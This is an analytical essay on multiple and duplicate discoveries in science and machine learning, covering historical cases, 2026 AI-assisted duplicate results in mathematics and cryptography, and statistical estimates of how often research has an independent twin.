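A delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a few weeks or a decade, though the record cannot rule out either. The practical loss might have been smaller at first, since ELMo, an influential language model from February 2018, still used recurrent networks.

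### Discoveries that nobody else was close to making

In 2024 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth asked readers of the forum LessWrong for examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. Wentworth argued that researchers who hope to change the course of science should learn from those. The opening examples included Claude Shannon's information theory, whose nearest precursor Wentworth placed 20 years earlier, and Einstein's special relativity.

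Shannon's work is a fairly good example of research that others would not soon have done. One commenter noted that he opened a field and largely completed it in one go, which usually takes several people many years. Special relativity is a weaker example, because Einstein himself later described it as ripe for discovery in 1905. General relativity is a better one, since the few people who came close were arguably following Einstein's own work. The evidence is strongest for Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which other scientists rediscovered only after more than 30 years.

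But Mendel's example also shows a problem with the criterion. As a commenter pointed out, it is hard to confirm that nobody else was close to a discovery unless it went unnoticed for a long time, and an unnoticed discovery has little effect. A discovery that the field takes up at once may be a forestalled multiple, meaning one that others would have made if it had not already been published.

Another reply concerned Edward Lorenz, who came across chaos in a computer simulation of the weather in 1961. Few people were running such simulations then. The commenter guessed that ten times as many people might have been running them by 1970 and a hundred times as many by 1980, and argued that one of them would have noticed the same thing. If Lorenz had been irreplaceable, it would be a strange coincidence that the discovery came so early in the history of computers.

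If simulation work grew steadily at the commenter's rates, the work done by 1961 was about 1 per cent of the total done by 1980. Suppose exactly one person was going to find chaos by 1980, and every unit of work was equally likely to produce the discovery. The chance of finding it by 1961 would then be about 1 in 100. An early discovery is much less surprising if many people would have made it. The argument is weaker if the first users of a tool are unusually able, or if people remember early successes and forget the tools that produced no early discoveries.

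The players who got GPT-3 to write out its reasoning within weeks fit this pattern well. The transformer fits less well. When it appeared in 2017, attention was nearly three years old and the use of graphics processors for neural networks was older still, so its timing is weaker evidence that others were about to find it.

### Finding an idea and showing that it works

In these histories, one person finds an idea, and someone, often another person, shows that it works well enough for others to adopt it. These are separate achievements, each with its own expected delay, but a single publication date tends to merge them.

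| Idea | In print or in use | Convincing demonstration | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation, small networks | 1970 | 1986 | 16 |
| Backpropagation, deep networks | 1970 | 2010 | 40 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 5 |
| Chain of thought | 2020 | 2022 | 1.5 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 0 |

Even after 1986, many researchers thought that networks with many layers could not learn by backpropagation alone and first had to be trained without labels. According to Schmidhuber's history, Dan Cireșan and others in Schmidhuber's group overturned this belief in 2010 by training a deep network on graphics processors and setting a record on handwritten digits. A related network from the same group began winning image-recognition contests in May 2011. LeCun dates the decisive event to late 2012, when Hinton's Toronto students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever did much better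 than existing methods on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. So a demonstration, like a discovery, can be made by more than one group at about the same time, and here cheap graphics processors were probably the shared cause. Without the Toronto group, researchers might have taken a little longer to accept the method, but another team had already shown much of what it could do.

The original discovery mattered more if the people who later made the idea work had built on it. Rumelhart's group did not know of Linnainmaa's thesis, so the 1986 article would have been the same without it. Sohl-Dickstein's paper drew little attention for five years, but it mattered because Ho's group built directly on it. With the transformer, one team both proposed the idea and made it work. The paper's note on contributions credits Jakob Uszkoreit, a coauthor of Parikh's 2016 paper, with proposing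 to replace recurrence with self-attention, and credits colleagues with designing the components and building the models. If Uszkoreit had published only the proposal, it might also have gone undeveloped for years.

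## Duplicate discoveries made with AI systems in 2026

Backpropagation was in print for 16 years before neural network researchers took it up. AI systems could greatly shorten such delays, because thousands of them can search for ideas in parallel and they do a growing share of research, including on machine learning. Three cases from 2026 show how quickly a second discoverer can now appear. The cases come from mathematics and cryptography, where true duplicates are easier to recognise.

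### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted twice

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition has a form like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A program can solve it by trying all 2ⁿ combinations of values for *n* variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems are hard too, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

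OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Apart from smaller factors, its algorithm takes

2^(O(n log log n/√log n))

steps. The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed c can work. It shrinks very slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and falls to one half only when *n* is about 10⁷⁷. The result matters to theorists, but Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the standard practical method.

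Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, so OpenAI's announcement cannot have been the source. The one-day gap reflects when the companies chose to publish, since Anthropic had already had its algorithm for 11 days. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, but theirs are follower papers.

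The two companies are rivals with separate models, which is good evidence of independence. But with AI systems we need to know what the models had read, as well as whether the researchers talked to each other. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that on 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including a faster method of matrix multiplication. Anthropic's model could have picked up a useful technique from these. Both algorithms count the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. That might point to a common source, or this kind of method might naturally count solutions.

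Models from different companies learn from much the same books, papers and websites. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Two such models are therefore not fully independent, even if they have had no contact.

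Whatever the models had in common, the case is evidence that OpenAI's paper was replaceable, because the field could still have had Anthropic's refutation almost immediately without it. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would have found a refutation soon without either company, since human researchers had not found one in 27 years.

### One model, two proofs

Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop someone who intercepts an encrypted message from splitting it into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that two groups proved on the same day that an efficient scheme needs no such assumptions. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses, submitted their paper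 at 10:35 a.m. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted another three hours and 18 minutes later.

Both papers credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the main ideas. Ragavan ran it for two hours at a time, checking its progress and redirecting it between runs. Ananth and Sahai used it inside a system built at UCLA that helps models propose solutions and criticise them. Ragavan and Sahai had also heard the question posed at the same talk earlier that month. Ananth's student Yao-Ting Lin was a friend of both groups, but learned of both proofs only on the day of submission.

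The researchers therefore worked independently, but the source of their ideas was the same. Some simple probability shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the chance that a model solves a given problem in one attempt. If one group has solved a problem with the model, the chance that a second group will also solve it is

(average of s²)/(average of s),

where both averages run over all the problems the groups might have tried. Suppose the overall success rate is 10 per cent. If every problem has the same 10 per cent chance, the second group will solve only a tenth of the problems that the first group solved. If the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, the second group will solve all of them. Real models are presumably somewhere in between. A second success suggests that the problem was well within the model's reach, but says very little about people who don't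 have the model.

Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. With the model, he had a paper about two weeks after starting. The model may not account for all of the difference, because the mathematics had also advanced. Earlier in 2026, Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme that the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai, but without a proof of the stronger security. Broadbent said that in hindsight it was "an obvious thing to look into."

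So either paper was replaceable within hours, but the talk may have been harder to replace. Ananth says that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. If so, the person who picks the question greatly affects when the answer appears, as does anyone who published the parts the model combines.

### Navier–Stokes and the rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the company started the first of them.

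Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on closely related problems. They were extending a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 15 August they proved blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The two sides therefore proved different theorems, which are alike only in using an outside force to make a fluid blow up.

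Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI reached the result independently. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports his reasons: almost nobody else was using smooth forcing, and OpenAI began only after hearing of the pair's progress. Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex, and OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained on them. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone.

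OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. The official problem has four versions, two of them with an outside force, and OpenAI gave all four to separate groups of agents. Its agents also solved the Euler problem without a force, which the pair had not done. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations false. But OpenAI conceded it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

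The choice of forcing is weak evidence of copying, since anyone who tried every version of the problem would have tried it. The different Euler result also suggests that the agents found their own approach, although Buckmaster disputes that the approaches differ. What the model learned in training is harder to assess. An OpenAI spokesperson later said it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this statement and asked why the denial covered only two months. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts.

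Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. It is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. The news site TNW points out that researchers currently have only a laboratory's word that its tools are safe to use on unpublished work. For earlier discoveries, we could ask whether one group had read the other's preprint. When a group's software supplier is also its competitor, even an unpublished draft may have reached the competitor, and only the supplier has the records. An outside audit of the training data and the agents' logs could establish whether that happened.

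Even if no data leaked, the timing was not independent. OpenAI says it launched the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later traced the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge and learned that their result was about the Euler equations. A partly false rumour containing no mathematics was enough to start a successful search. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

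The few days between the pair's work becoming known and OpenAI's proof therefore don't measure how long OpenAI would have taken without them. It had a new model whose performance it considered a "step change", so it would probably have tried famous problems soon anyway. I guess the proof would have come weeks or months later, but the record doesn't show this. The effect on other researchers could last longer. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that people may stop sharing promising directions if a rumour can lead a rival to apply this much computing power to them. Scientists hid early results in Merton's day too, but a rival can now put 10,000 agents on a problem within hours of hearing about it.

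### How alike machine-generated ideas are

In all three cases, people gave the models a question that others had already stated. Researchers also have to choose which questions to ask, and the evidence suggests that when models do this, they repeat themselves and one another.

In an early experiment, described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas on a topic. They then used a program to discard any idea too similar to an earlier one, which left only about 200. In Price's orchard, 4,000 men reaching at random for 4,000 apples would touch about 2,500 of them. The model's result was closer to what would happen if there were only about 200 apples. Yet expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Each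 idea can look original on its own because the repetition is visible only when someone generates thousands.

The number 200 depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, and the model is long out of date. A different prompt might also have given more variety, but using several models may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests. When 25 of them were asked for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, where identical texts score 1.

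Models that choose the same metaphor might still differ on a hard technical problem. Published science offers more direct, though older, evidence. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41 million papers and found that research using AI covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent narrower than other research. Most of the papers that used AI did so to analyse data, so the range may have narrowed because researchers moved towards subjects with plenty of data, rather than because chatbots suggested similar ideas.

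### Cheap search and crowded search

One reading of these results is that cheap search now makes research on nearly any well-posed question replaceable within weeks. Willison priced the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents used across all the problems at $15 million, or $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm would cost $700. This estimate is rough because the models differ and it leaves out failed attempts on other problems. Still, a university department could afford many searches of that size if it had access to the model.

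But the successes are a selected group. OpenAI's system solved under 10 per cent of the problems behind the October manuscripts. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he still believes P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. His opinion deserves some weight, but not much, because in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and he now says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

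Alternatively, similar models may produce the same ideas and miss others. We would then see many more duplicate discoveries, and they would make research look more replaceable than it is, because an idea that no model proposes leaves no record. If most research groups come to rely on the same two or three strong models, the whole field will miss the ideas those models miss, however many people use them.

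I think both are partly right, depending on whether someone has already asked the question. For a famous problem with a clear test of success, the discovery rate is now very high once a model is good enough. The rate may have risen much less for ideas that nobody has framed. Deep learning has examples of both. In the 1960s Widrow and Hoff knew they wanted to train two layers, and an AI system might have suggested smooth units within minutes. A system might have kept Ho's simplified diffusion objective or discarded it, depending on whether it was told to improve the pictures or the likelihood.

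Testing is also slower in machine learning than in mathematics. A program can check a formal proof in hours, but a new network design may need a long training run to show whether it works. AI search is therefore likely to duplicate ideas that are quick to test, such as position interpolation, first. The transformer would be harder to duplicate.

Laboratories could test the extent of crowding by giving models from several companies the same thousand open problems, without hints or access to each other's results. If two models each solved 100, they would be expected to share about 10 by chance. A much larger overlap could still mean only that some problems are easier, so the laboratories would need to compare problems of similar difficulty. To study unasked questions, they could train a model only on text from before June 2017 and ask it for better methods of machine translation. How often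 it proposed something like the transformer would be evidence about the delay, which a pair of publication dates can't provide.

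## How often research papers have an independent twin

Examples of multiple discovery, such as calculus, natural selection and flow matching, cannot show how common it is. Researchers who have counted independent twins across a whole population of papers, projects or inventions report rates from 0.02 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. The rates differ mainly because the researchers define a twin differently and allow anywhere from a few months to decades between the two discoveries.

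### Scientists who lost a race

In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another scientist had ever published one of their discoveries before they did. *Competition in Science* (1974) reports that more than 60 per cent said yes. Clancy gives the figure as 63 per cent, and 16 per cent said it had happened more than once.

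These figures cover whole careers, so the risk to any one project was much smaller. When asked about their current work, 1.2 per cent of the scientists said that someone had already anticipated it. Clancy doubles this to about 2.5 per cent per project, assuming that the scientists were halfway through their projects on average and that the risk was constant. The estimate depends on the answers of roughly 23 people. It may also be too low, because a scientist who gives up after losing a race no longer counts that project as current. At 2.5 per cent, a scientist would need about 39 projects to reach a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one race, a lot for anyone in mid-career. However, the scientists judged for themselves whether a rival had made the same discovery, and some may have been too quick to think so.

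*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses deposit records from structural biology, so it doesn't rely on memory or self-assessment. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before either version is public, neither can have copied it from the other's publication.

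A team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a pair of linked proteins on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited the same structure a week later. Irvine's version became public in June and appeared in *Science*. Leiden's came out in August in a less prominent journal, although Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine did.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 per cent. If each race counts as one discovery, the share is about 2.5 per cent. Clancy quotes a similar figure, 2.9 per cent of proteins, from a 2020 draft of the study. These are low estimates of how many projects had a rival, because they leave out teams that had done their experiments but not yet deposited a structure. The 67,297 projects also include later work on proteins whose structures were already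 public, which could not have been part of a race to be first.

The study also weakens Merton's argument that scientists' anxiety about rivals was a sign that rivals were close behind. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average estimated a 27 per cent chance of being beaten between submission and publication. The true figure was 3 per cent. Scientists may know that they have rivals but greatly overestimate how close those rivals are.

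### Keywords, paper twins and patents

Few fields have anything like the Protein Data Bank, so other researchers have looked for indirect signs of duplication. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words new to that field. Clancy reports that 3,488 such words first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and came up again in a later year. For 197 of them (5.6 per cent), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year.

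Painter and colleagues then examined five words that recurred in every later year ("metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome") and the 22 papers that had introduced them. Nineteen of the papers were independent, meaning they shared no authors and did not cite each other. But other biologists already used all five words, so two groups that start writing about triglycerides in the same year may have borrowed the same concept without making the same discovery.

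Michaël Bikard, a management researcher, instead used citations to find twins. Scientists tend to cite two papers side by side when they regard them as the same discovery. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard describes using this habit to find 10,927 pairs of "idea twins" automatically in PubMed, a medical database. PubMed has about 29 million papers, so fewer than 0.1 per cent belong to a pair. But as Clancy points out, the method works only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full. It therefore misses twins that other scientists rarely cited.

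American patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the patent office favoured the first person to invent something over the first to apply, and it opened a contest called an interference when two applications claimed the same invention. Clancy compares the 1,329 decisions in such contests between 1998 and 2014 with 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02 per cent. That figure excludes inventors who noticed a rival's patent and never applied.

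Rejected patent applications suggest a higher rate. Over roughly a decade, examiners cited about 14 per cent of a large sample of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections were serious enough to block the application, so about 8 per cent of patents may have had a real reinvention. The true rate could be lower because some applicants may have been imitators, or higher because other inventors searched the records first and gave up.

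### Major inventions

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, got a much higher figure in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of historically important inventions, and checked whether anyone else had tried to make each one. For 105 of them (55 per cent), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38 per cent), someone else had succeeded or come close.

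Potter tried to leave out copies, so he does not count Thomas Hancock, who developed a process for vulcanising rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Where historians called two inventions independent, Potter generally accepted their judgement. His categories are also broad. He includes the steam turbine because Gustaf de Laval built one in 1882 and Charles Parsons built another in 1884, although their designs were different. Schmookler complained that the steamboat category on the 1922 list was too broad in the same way.

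| Source | What it counts | Share with a twin | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent interferences | Successful applications | 0.02% | While the patent contest is open |
| Hagstrom's survey | Research projects | About 2.5% | The length of a project |
| Hill and Stein | Protein-structure projects | 5% | A few months |
| Painter and colleagues | Words new to a field | 5.6% | The same year |
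| Potter | Major inventions | 38% | No fixed limit |

The share of discoveries found to have twins depends heavily on how long a study gives rivals to finish. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance per year that a rival will make a given discovery. A study that counts only rivals who finish within four months will find twins for about 7 per cent of discoveries, and one that allows a single month will find them for fewer than 2 per cent, even though the discoveries are equally replaceable in both. Potter counts attempts at an electric telegraph from 1804 onwards as forerunners of Samuel Morse's, which began in 1832, so part of the difference between 38 and 5 per cent comes from the longer period.

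### Why important ideas have more twins

The rest of the difference probably comes from how important the problems are. In the 2020 draft that Clancy cites, papers on proteins that two teams had solved independently averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins that only one team had solved. The citation gap alone does not show that important problems attract more rivals, because a race might itself draw attention to a protein.

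Hill and Stein addressed that possibility in a companion study by predicting how many citations a structure would receive, using only facts known before work on it began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Similarly, in Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work received more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even after accounting for how much they had published.

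How often the average paper has an independent twin is a poor guide to how often famous papers do. Most papers have little influence and few potential rivals, whereas in 2023 many people wanted cheaper alternatives to RLHF or longer context windows. But researchers crowd around problems that look important at the time, and Clancy argues that the ideas at greatest risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later. Diffusion models, for example, were introduced in 2015 but attracted little interest until 2020.

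Potter doubts that this risk is large, because the share of multiples is high even though the Wikipedia timeline includes inventions and discoveries that people recognised as important only afterwards. He calls this weak evidence, since he did not separate those from the ones recognised at the time. The timeline also has a selection problem, because it cannot include inventions that everybody missed.

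### What citation networks can and cannot detect

Computers can now search for multiples among millions of papers. Li and colleagues did this with the D-index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. Let N_i be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, N_j the number that cite it together with something from its reference list, and N_k the number that cite only its references. Then

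D = (N_i − N_j)/(N_i + N_j + N_k).

A high D value means that later authors cite the paper but not its predecessors. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 journal papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, then grouped those that had replaced the same predecessor, treating papers in the same group as a multiple discovery. By this definition, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made a multiple discovery in the 1930s, because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems.

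As on Merton's list, there were more very large groups than the Poisson model predicts, and the protein races had a similar distribution. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their definition does not require the papers in a group to be independent. Another of their examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen one of the Franklin group's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model. The study also leaves out conference papers, and therefore most machine learning research.

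*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) demonstrates another weakness of the D-index, which is that a single citation can turn a paper's score from positive to negative. Suppose that eight later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both, and ten cite only the references. D is then (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. If the eight also cite a twin paper, and the original paper adds that twin to its reference list, all eight move from the first group to the second, and D falls to (0 − 10)/20, or −0.5.

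This happened to Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass. It cites a paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the same result independently. Kim and colleagues calculate that this one reference lowered its D from 0.28 to −0.27. Englert and Brout's paper has a D of 0.15. Both scores fall below the 0.2 cutoff that Li and colleagues used, so their search would miss one of the best-known multiples in modern physics.

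Kim and colleagues proposed a method that works despite such citations. A program follows chains of citations at random and learns two lists of numbers, or vectors, for each paper. The past vector represents the work that the paper builds on, and the future vector represents the work that builds on it. Two papers have similar future vectors if later researchers use them in similar ways.

Among 332,518 physics papers, the researchers found 18,417 pairs from the same year with the closest future vectors. They read the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations and judged that 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries. But for 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, so only 34 of the 80, or 43 per cent, had an independent twin. The method is evidently good at finding candidates among highly cited papers, but this result does not show how many physics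 papers have a twin.

### A search through machine-learning papers

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the same approach to machine learning, using 36,113 accepted and rejected submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 2017 to 2025. Annual submissions rose from 489 to 11,663 over that period. Only 62 per cent of the papers had enough citation data for a future vector. The table shows how many pairs remained after each filter.

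| Requirement | Pairs left |
| --- | --- |
| Same year, and future vectors with a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1 | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers in one of 113 topics | 162 |
| Both papers in the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests three reasons. Preprints spread ideas so quickly that people read about and cite discoveries they might otherwise have made themselves. Research topics change so fast that one version of an idea may become the standard reference before both papers reach a conference. And papers can look alike because they aim at the same benchmark, even when they report different discoveries.

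The comparison with physics is poorly supported. The low figure for AI comes from a final check for real twins, which only 0.2 per cent of the 483,809 pairs passed. Most of those pairs were included because their papers have almost no citations, which leaves the program too little information to tell them apart. One of the two most similar pairs joins a paper on representing networks with one on updating a statistical regression. The 0.2 per cent is therefore a share of these largely accidental pairs rather than of papers, and Kim and colleagues' 2025 preprint has no equivalent figure for physics. The closest available comparison is the hit rate among the best candidates. In physics, 64 of 80 papers were simultaneous discoveries, and at ICLR, 61 of the 80 most similar pairs passed Huang's check.

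That check is unreliable too. A pair passes if neither paper cites the other and at least 20 per cent of the papers citing the less-cited one also cite the other. If the less-cited paper has only three citations, one paper citing both is enough. Of the 162 remaining pairs, 115 passed, but only 4 of the 162 share a topic, so at least 111 of the pairs that passed match papers on different topics. Some may be real twins that the program sorted badly, but it is hard to believe that most are.

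The one same-topic pair that Huang presents as confirmed does not look like a single discovery either, because neither paper could have been used in place of the other. Both are from 2023 and concern robots that handle objects. *Toward Learning Geometric Eigen-Lengths Crucial for Robotic Fitting Tasks* is about learning which measurements decide whether an object will fit somewhere, and *A Massively Parallel Benchmark for Safe Dexterous Manipulation* introduces a set of tests for robot hands.

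### Would flow matching have passed?

The three flow matching papers are a good test because all appeared at ICLR in 2023 and the evidence that they were independent is strong. They meet the requirements on year and authorship, and they almost certainly have enough citations. If their future vectors were similar enough and the program gave each paper a topic, the three pairs they form would be among the 162. They could also account for three of the four pairs that share a topic.

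The three papers would then fail the final check, because each one, in its conference version or a revision, acknowledges the other two as concurrent. Huang's rule treats a citation between two papers as a sign that one built on the other. Kim and colleagues instead identified their 34 papers as independent because the authors mentioned their counterparts. Most of those 34 would probably fail the ICLR check too. Huang's rule therefore removes the best-documented cases and keeps pairs whose authors may never have heard of each other because they worked on different subjects.

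A search within one conference also misses any twin that appeared elsewhere. If authors chose evenly and independently among three large conferences, only a third of the twins of ICLR papers would be at ICLR. Kaiokendev published the discovery of position interpolation in a blog post, so no search of conference papers could find it.

Huang's most convincing explanation is the one about preprints, but it does not imply that AI research is harder to replace. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 per cent of structural biologists said that they rarely or never share their findings before journal publication, so their rivals often finish the same project. A machine-learning group may see a rival's preprint within a day and stop. If the same number of people worked on an idea in each field, machine learning would produce fewer twins and more forestalled multiples.

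The search may have found so few pairs partly because topics change quickly. If one group's paper reaches ICLR a year after the other's, the same-year requirement excludes the pair, even if the groups worked independently. Shared benchmarks can explain why some candidates are not real twins, but they should increase the number of candidates.

### What a better count would need

Hill and Stein list three obstacles to counting races, and all three apply to machine learning. The questions are often open-ended, the similarity of two papers is hard to measure, and researchers who lose a race may abandon the work without leaving a record. A better count would start with a random sample of papers, then search all conference papers, preprints and blog posts for twins of each one. If about 3 per cent of papers had a twin, a sample of 1,100 would be enough to estimate that share to within about one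 percentage point.

Software would first have to narrow the field, since the 2025 ICLR submissions alone form 68 million possible pairs. People would then have to judge the remaining matches, deciding separately whether two papers share a general approach and whether they share a specific method. Papers that use the word "concurrent" would need a closer look, and the groups' earlier work and contacts would help show whether they were independent. To find abandoned projects, researchers could ask people who published related work what they had been working on when each sampled paper came out, much as Hagstrom asked scientists about their whole careers.

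ICLR's deadline could serve the same purpose as the Protein Data Bank's period of secrecy. Everyone submits by the same date, and the conference later publishes both accepted and rejected papers. If two submissions contain the same idea and neither was public before the deadline, neither group can have taken it from the other's paper. The stochastic interpolants and flow matching papers meet this standard, because the earlier of their two preprints appeared two days after the deadline, but rectified flow does not, because its preprint had already been public for three weeks. Counting such pairs for each year since 2017 would also show whether twins became more common as submissions grew 24-fold.

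## What a short gap says about the expected delay

Counts of twins show how often a second discoverer appears within a given period. To judge whether a paper was replaceable, we have to convert such a count, or the gap between one pair of twins, into an expected delay. Probability theory lets us do this, but a single gap provides very little information about the expected delay.

### From a discovery rate to a delay

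Suppose that the rest of the field finds an idea at a constant rate λ. The chance that the idea is still missing after a time t is then

e^(−λt),

and the expected delay is 1/λ. At a rate of one half per year, the expected delay is two years, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the idea will take longer than that.

If the rate of discovery is constant, the expected remaining wait does not depend on how long people have already missed the idea, which is easy to overlook. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, estimated that mathematicians settle a famous conjecture at a rate of 0.01 per year, and gave P versus NP a 41 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. That matches the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when the problem took its modern form. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years,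 so at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only about 11 per cent.

A constant rate fits old mathematical conjectures fairly well. Hisano and Sornette studied 144 conjectures, 60 of which had been settled, and could not reject an exponential distribution of waiting times with a mean of 100 years. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, also found an exponential pattern, with half the conjectures settled after about 117 years, which implies a mean of 169. Both used lists from Wikipedia, so their results are not independent. Such lists also leave out many conjectures that were settled within a few years, so the true average wait is probably much shorter.

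Clancy applied the same reasoning to research in general. If a project takes a year and has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of losing a race in that time, and this chance stays the same every year, an idea that its discoverer drops has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of still being missing after twenty years. The expected delay is 33 to 50 years. If the project takes two years, the chance of the idea still being missing after twenty years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. An important idea with a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year has a 12 per cent chance of still being missing after twenty years, and its expected delay is a little under ten years.

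These results depend heavily on the period that the 2 to 3 per cent covers. Part of the evidence for that figure comes from protein structures, where Hill and Stein counted only races that finished within a few months. A 2.5 per cent chance in four months is about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, only 22 per cent of ideas would still be missing after twenty years, and the expected delay would be about 13 years. Clancy's lower rates may therefore be too pessimistic for this field.

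Periods when scientists could not read each other's work offer a rough check. Clancy describes research finding that the share of citations going to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent during the First World War. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended, so they were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, even though he asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

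But if the lowest rates were right, most Soviet discoveries should have been missing from American mathematics, and their arrival around 1990 should have transformed it. Clancy sees no clear sign of such a large effect. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

### What one gap can show

If the second group was independent, the gap is how much later the discovery would have appeared without the first group. For example, flow matching would have appeared 23 days later without the Texas paper. But someone deciding whether to start a similar project doesn't know whether a rival will finish three weeks or three years later, so they need the average delay.

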